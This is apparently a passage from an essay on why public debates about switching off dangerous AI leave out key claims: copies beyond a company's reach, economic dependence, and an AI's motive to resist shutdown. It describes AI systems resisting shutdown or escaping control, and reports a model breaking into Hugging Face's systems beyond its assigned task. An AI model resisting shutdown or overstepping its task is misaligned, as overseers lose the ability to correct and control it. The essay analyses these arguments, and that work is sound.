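The writer predicted in the post that people's emotional attachment to AI systems would create as much pressure against unplugging them as economic dependence would. This prediction has held up well. Two years later, users attached to GPT-4o got OpenAI to bring it back.

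### One machine and one hand

The simplest explanation for the missing claims is the word "unplug", which suggests one machine, one cable and someone standing beside it. For some machines this is accurate. At Tyson's 2018 debate, the roboticist Helen Greiner said that people asked about a robot vacuum cleaner had imagined a Terminator pushing a vacuum around the house. Their fear went away once they saw a real Roomba, she said, because "if it gets uppity, you just give it a whack". A Roomba's owner can see the whole machine, and stopping it only leaves the floor dirty.

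Someone who pictures unplugging a large service is imagining a design that a competent engineer would have rejected. The forum post's writer points out that engineers even plan for somebody pulling out the power supply.

This explains less than it seems to, however, because the picture is easy to correct. Axios tells readers in one sentence that there is "no single plug to pull", and Garwood compares switching off a superintelligence to trying to delete the internet by smashing your router. Fewer writers correct the other half of the picture, in which the person pulling the plug seems to be nobody in particular and has nothing to lose.

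Replacing the word doesn't necessarily help either. Dahlgren defines switching off as deleting the model's weights, which is much more exact than "unplugging", and remarks that deleting files is easy enough. The post then discusses why a company, a government or the public might not want to delete the weights, but it doesn't mention that other people may have copies.

Lack of time is another plausible explanation. In a talk of about 16 minutes, Bostrom took eight seconds to say that a shutdown is hard if people have grown dependent on the system, and to ask where the internet's off switch is. He then spent nearly two minutes on how an intelligent adversary would anticipate threats and escape. About a minute before he came to the objection, he had explained why an AI might resist being shut down, using the example of an AI that treats people as a threat because they could stop it from solving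 a maths problem. Anyone who repeats only his answer to "we'd just shut it off" will leave out that motive.

Yet some of the shortest items in the table do better than the longest. Dahlgren's post makes two of the three claims, and so does the AFP report, in a few hundred words. The 2026 debate had six experts and a whole evening. Part of the difference is probably whom people ask and what they ask. AFP's reporters questioned a computer security researcher, among others, and asked about the risks of a kill switch. A security researcher thinks about which machines a program runs on and what else will stop working if those machines are shut down. Tyson's panellists mostly discussed what AI might become and who should govern it.

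Speakers may also avoid these claims because the claims are uncertain and keep changing. Someone who says that a company wouldn't stop its system has to say which company, what it would lose and how likely the danger is, and may be wrong on all counts, while someone who says "it will be smarter than us" needs no figures. The table partly fits this explanation. None of the four items from before 2023 has more than a clause on where a system runs, but five of the seven later items do, and by then people had more real agents and incidents to talk about. However, most of the later items are also written, so the format could also explain the pattern.

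### What survives retelling

Most people who give the outwitting reply heard it from someone else, and experiments suggest how it changes as people pass it on. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier reported the most relevant experiment in 2015. They arranged 150 people in 15 chains of ten. The first person in each chain read media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

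As participants passed the information along each chain, it became shorter and less accurate, and the chains' versions grew further apart. They passed on their sense of how risky triclosan was much more effectively than the facts. Participants adjusted the message to fit what they already thought, and this influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of the process, small initial biases tended to become more extreme, even if the original message contradicted them.

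If the same is true of arguments about AI, people will keep repeating the conclusion and the alarm after the reasons have dropped out. Losing any one premise breaks the argument, just as a shutdown that needs five conditions fails if any one of them does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an argument has four premises and each has an 80 percent chance of surviving any one retelling. All four would survive one retelling about 41 percent of the time and three retellings about 7 percent of the time. A memorable conclusion with a 95 percent chance of surviving each retelling would survive three about 86 percent of the time.

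Subject matter also affects what people remember. Alex Mesoudi and colleagues found in 2006 that people passed on stories about relationships and deception more fully and accurately than comparable material without social interaction. An AI that talks its guard into letting it out makes a better story than load balancers and lost revenue, because it involves two characters, one of whom betrays the other.

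Something similar happened to Bostrom's talk. He had said that shutting a system down was "not necessarily so easy" and that people should not be confident they had it under control. IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom* opened with the claim that the first AI to surpass human abilities would be impossible to switch off, though it later quoted one of his reasons, the remark about dependence. *Nick Bostrom on Artificial Superintelligence*, a short note on a Vienna university's website, gives none of his reasons. Its writer has heard the pull-the-plug argument many times and recommends Bostrom for explaining "beautifully" why it fails.

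It is reasonable to recommend a talk without summarising it, and people can't check every argument they rely on. But someone who has heard only the recommendation will struggle to defend the talk's conclusion. If asked why the AI would want to escape, or why nobody could cut its power, they can only repeat that the AI would be smarter.

These experiments apply only partly to the public exchange. Moussaïd and colleagues used facts about a chemical rather than an argument in which each step supports the next. Their participants also couldn't look anything up, whereas anyone who doubts a newspaper's account of a TED talk can watch the talk. The experiment had no critics, but in public an opponent may ask for the missing premise, as Sam Harris did with Yudkowsky.

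A later experiment suggests that such corrections may come too late. In 2018, Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills published a study in which 14 chains of eight people passed on written messages about either nuclear power, which many people dread, or food additives. The messages about nuclear power became increasingly negative. The sixth person in each chain also received the original balanced text, but this did little to restore the balance. People who want the missing claims to be passed on should probably include them from the start.

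### Defending the weak version

Retelling can't explain why people who know the reasons also fail to give them. Part of the explanation may be how they choose what to argue against. In a 2006 paper, the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin distinguished two forms of the straw man fallacy. In the familiar form, a speaker misrepresents the other side. In the second, the speaker refutes a weak version of the opposing view that somebody actually holds, and treats the whole view as refuted. The second form is harder to catch because every quotation may be accurate.

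Defenders of the worry about AI sometimes answer only the claim that we could unplug the computer or shoot it. Tyson used to say exactly that, and refuting it is useful if many people agree with him. But Winfield treated the plug as one safeguard among several, and Vermeer vouches only for a local cut-off. The reply that a superhuman AI would anticipate being unplugged hardly addresses either position.

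Critics also leave these claims out. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, wrote *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* for Persuasion in the summer of 2026. He describes the other side as believing that machines might "rise up, take over, and decide to wipe us all out", as in science fiction. Some people do believe something like this. A defender could reply that the danger doesn't depend on an uprising, because a system doing an assigned task on machines that nobody can reach might be bad enough. Or the defender could argue that a superintelligence could rise up and win.

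Taking up the challenge feels like the braver answer, but it is a poor bargain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI could outwit everyone who tried to stop it, a 20 percent chance that nobody could reach all its copies, and a 30 percent chance that the people in charge would refuse to stop it in time. If these are independent, the chance that at least one of them defeats the shutdown is

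1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7,

or about 50 percent. A defender who relies on outwitting alone is defending a claim with a 10 percent chance of being true when one with a 50 percent chance was available. The figures are only for illustration, but "at least one of these will happen" can never be less likely than any one of them alone.

The weak version also becomes more representative of what defenders say each time this happens. Once a well-known defender has argued on stage that an AI gets out of its box every time, critics can quote that claim without misrepresenting anyone. Listeners who find it far-fetched may then reject the whole worry, including the parts about copies and costs that they never heard.

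### When leaving the claims out makes sense

Some people have a principled reason to leave a claim out. Kaplan holds that computers have no intentions or goals apart from what people instruct them to do, and that a superintelligent AI would just sit waiting for input. If he is right, he has no need to discuss its incentives. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, told The Spectator much the same, adding that people would have time to stop a malevolent AI because deploying robots takes much longer than anyone imagines.

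Kaplan's own example shows what he misses by doing this. Writing a day after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face, he found the story reassuring because OpenAI's model finished its assigned task, which called for complex attacks, and reported the results instead of running off to "live large." But that task was enough to lead the model to break into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had asked it to do. So a critic who denies that AI has goals of its own still has to consider what it might do to complete its tasks.

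Where a system runs and how much harm stopping it would do don't depend on whether it has goals. Kaplan expects advanced AI soon to be driving cars, flying planes, teaching children and protecting people's health. He offers this as a reason for optimism, but these services would also fail if someone had to switch the AI off. Brooks's point about time is reasonable for robots, which somebody has to build and deliver, but it doesn't apply to software agents, which a company can start by the thousand in an afternoon.

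On the other side, a defender who assumes that the AI will be vastly superior may reasonably think the details unnecessary. If it can defeat any precaution, it makes little difference how many data centres it occupies or who would lose money from a shutdown. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to prevent anyone from building such a system, so stopping one afterwards matters less to them. Bostrom told his audience that a superintelligence would get out "sooner or later" and that the answer was to build one that shares human values. A longer discussion of dependence would not have advanced that argument either.

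But this fails to persuade anyone who doesn't accept the assumption, including people who might readily accept that companies hate to withdraw a profitable product. It can also make a defender too relaxed about the present. At the 2026 debate, Soares said that finding problems after release is "fine" while AI systems are still a lot dumber than people. Four months later, agents that were nowhere near superintelligent kept a leading AI company busy for ten days. Inspections, rehearsed shutdowns and clear authority to stop a test would all be useful against weaker systems, the only kind anyone has had to stop so far, but a defender who argues that no precaution can work gives people no reason to ask for them.

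### A fuller exchange

The missing claims can be stated briefly. Suppose a critic on a panel says, "If an AI system turned dangerous, the company would switch it off. Anthropic suspended two of its best models in June 2026, and nothing stopped the company."

A defender who wanted to include them could answer, "That works when one company runs every copy and wants to stop. I worry about the other cases. An agent can't finish its task once it's off, so it may have a reason to get around a shutdown, although most recent models obey a clear order they can verify. Some copies may be on machines the company doesn't control, and nobody can recall weights that anyone can download. The company might also lose a lot of money by stopping, while other people would bear most of the harm if it didn't."

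The critic might reply, "Those are reasons it could fail. In July 2026 the agents got into another company's computers, and ordinary security work was enough to stop them."

"It was," the defender could say, "but OpenAI took about a week to find out that the agents were its own, and they weren't trying to survive. I'd like every large AI company to show an outside inspector that it can stop a model completely, and to name the person who can order the shutdown at five on a Sunday morning. If the companies can stop their models within minutes, I'll be less worried about the systems they run themselves, but that would be no evidence about copies run by others."

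The critic could answer, "I'd support that test, and if a company failed it, I'd stop telling people that we can just unplug its systems, but you'd have to stop saying that nobody can."
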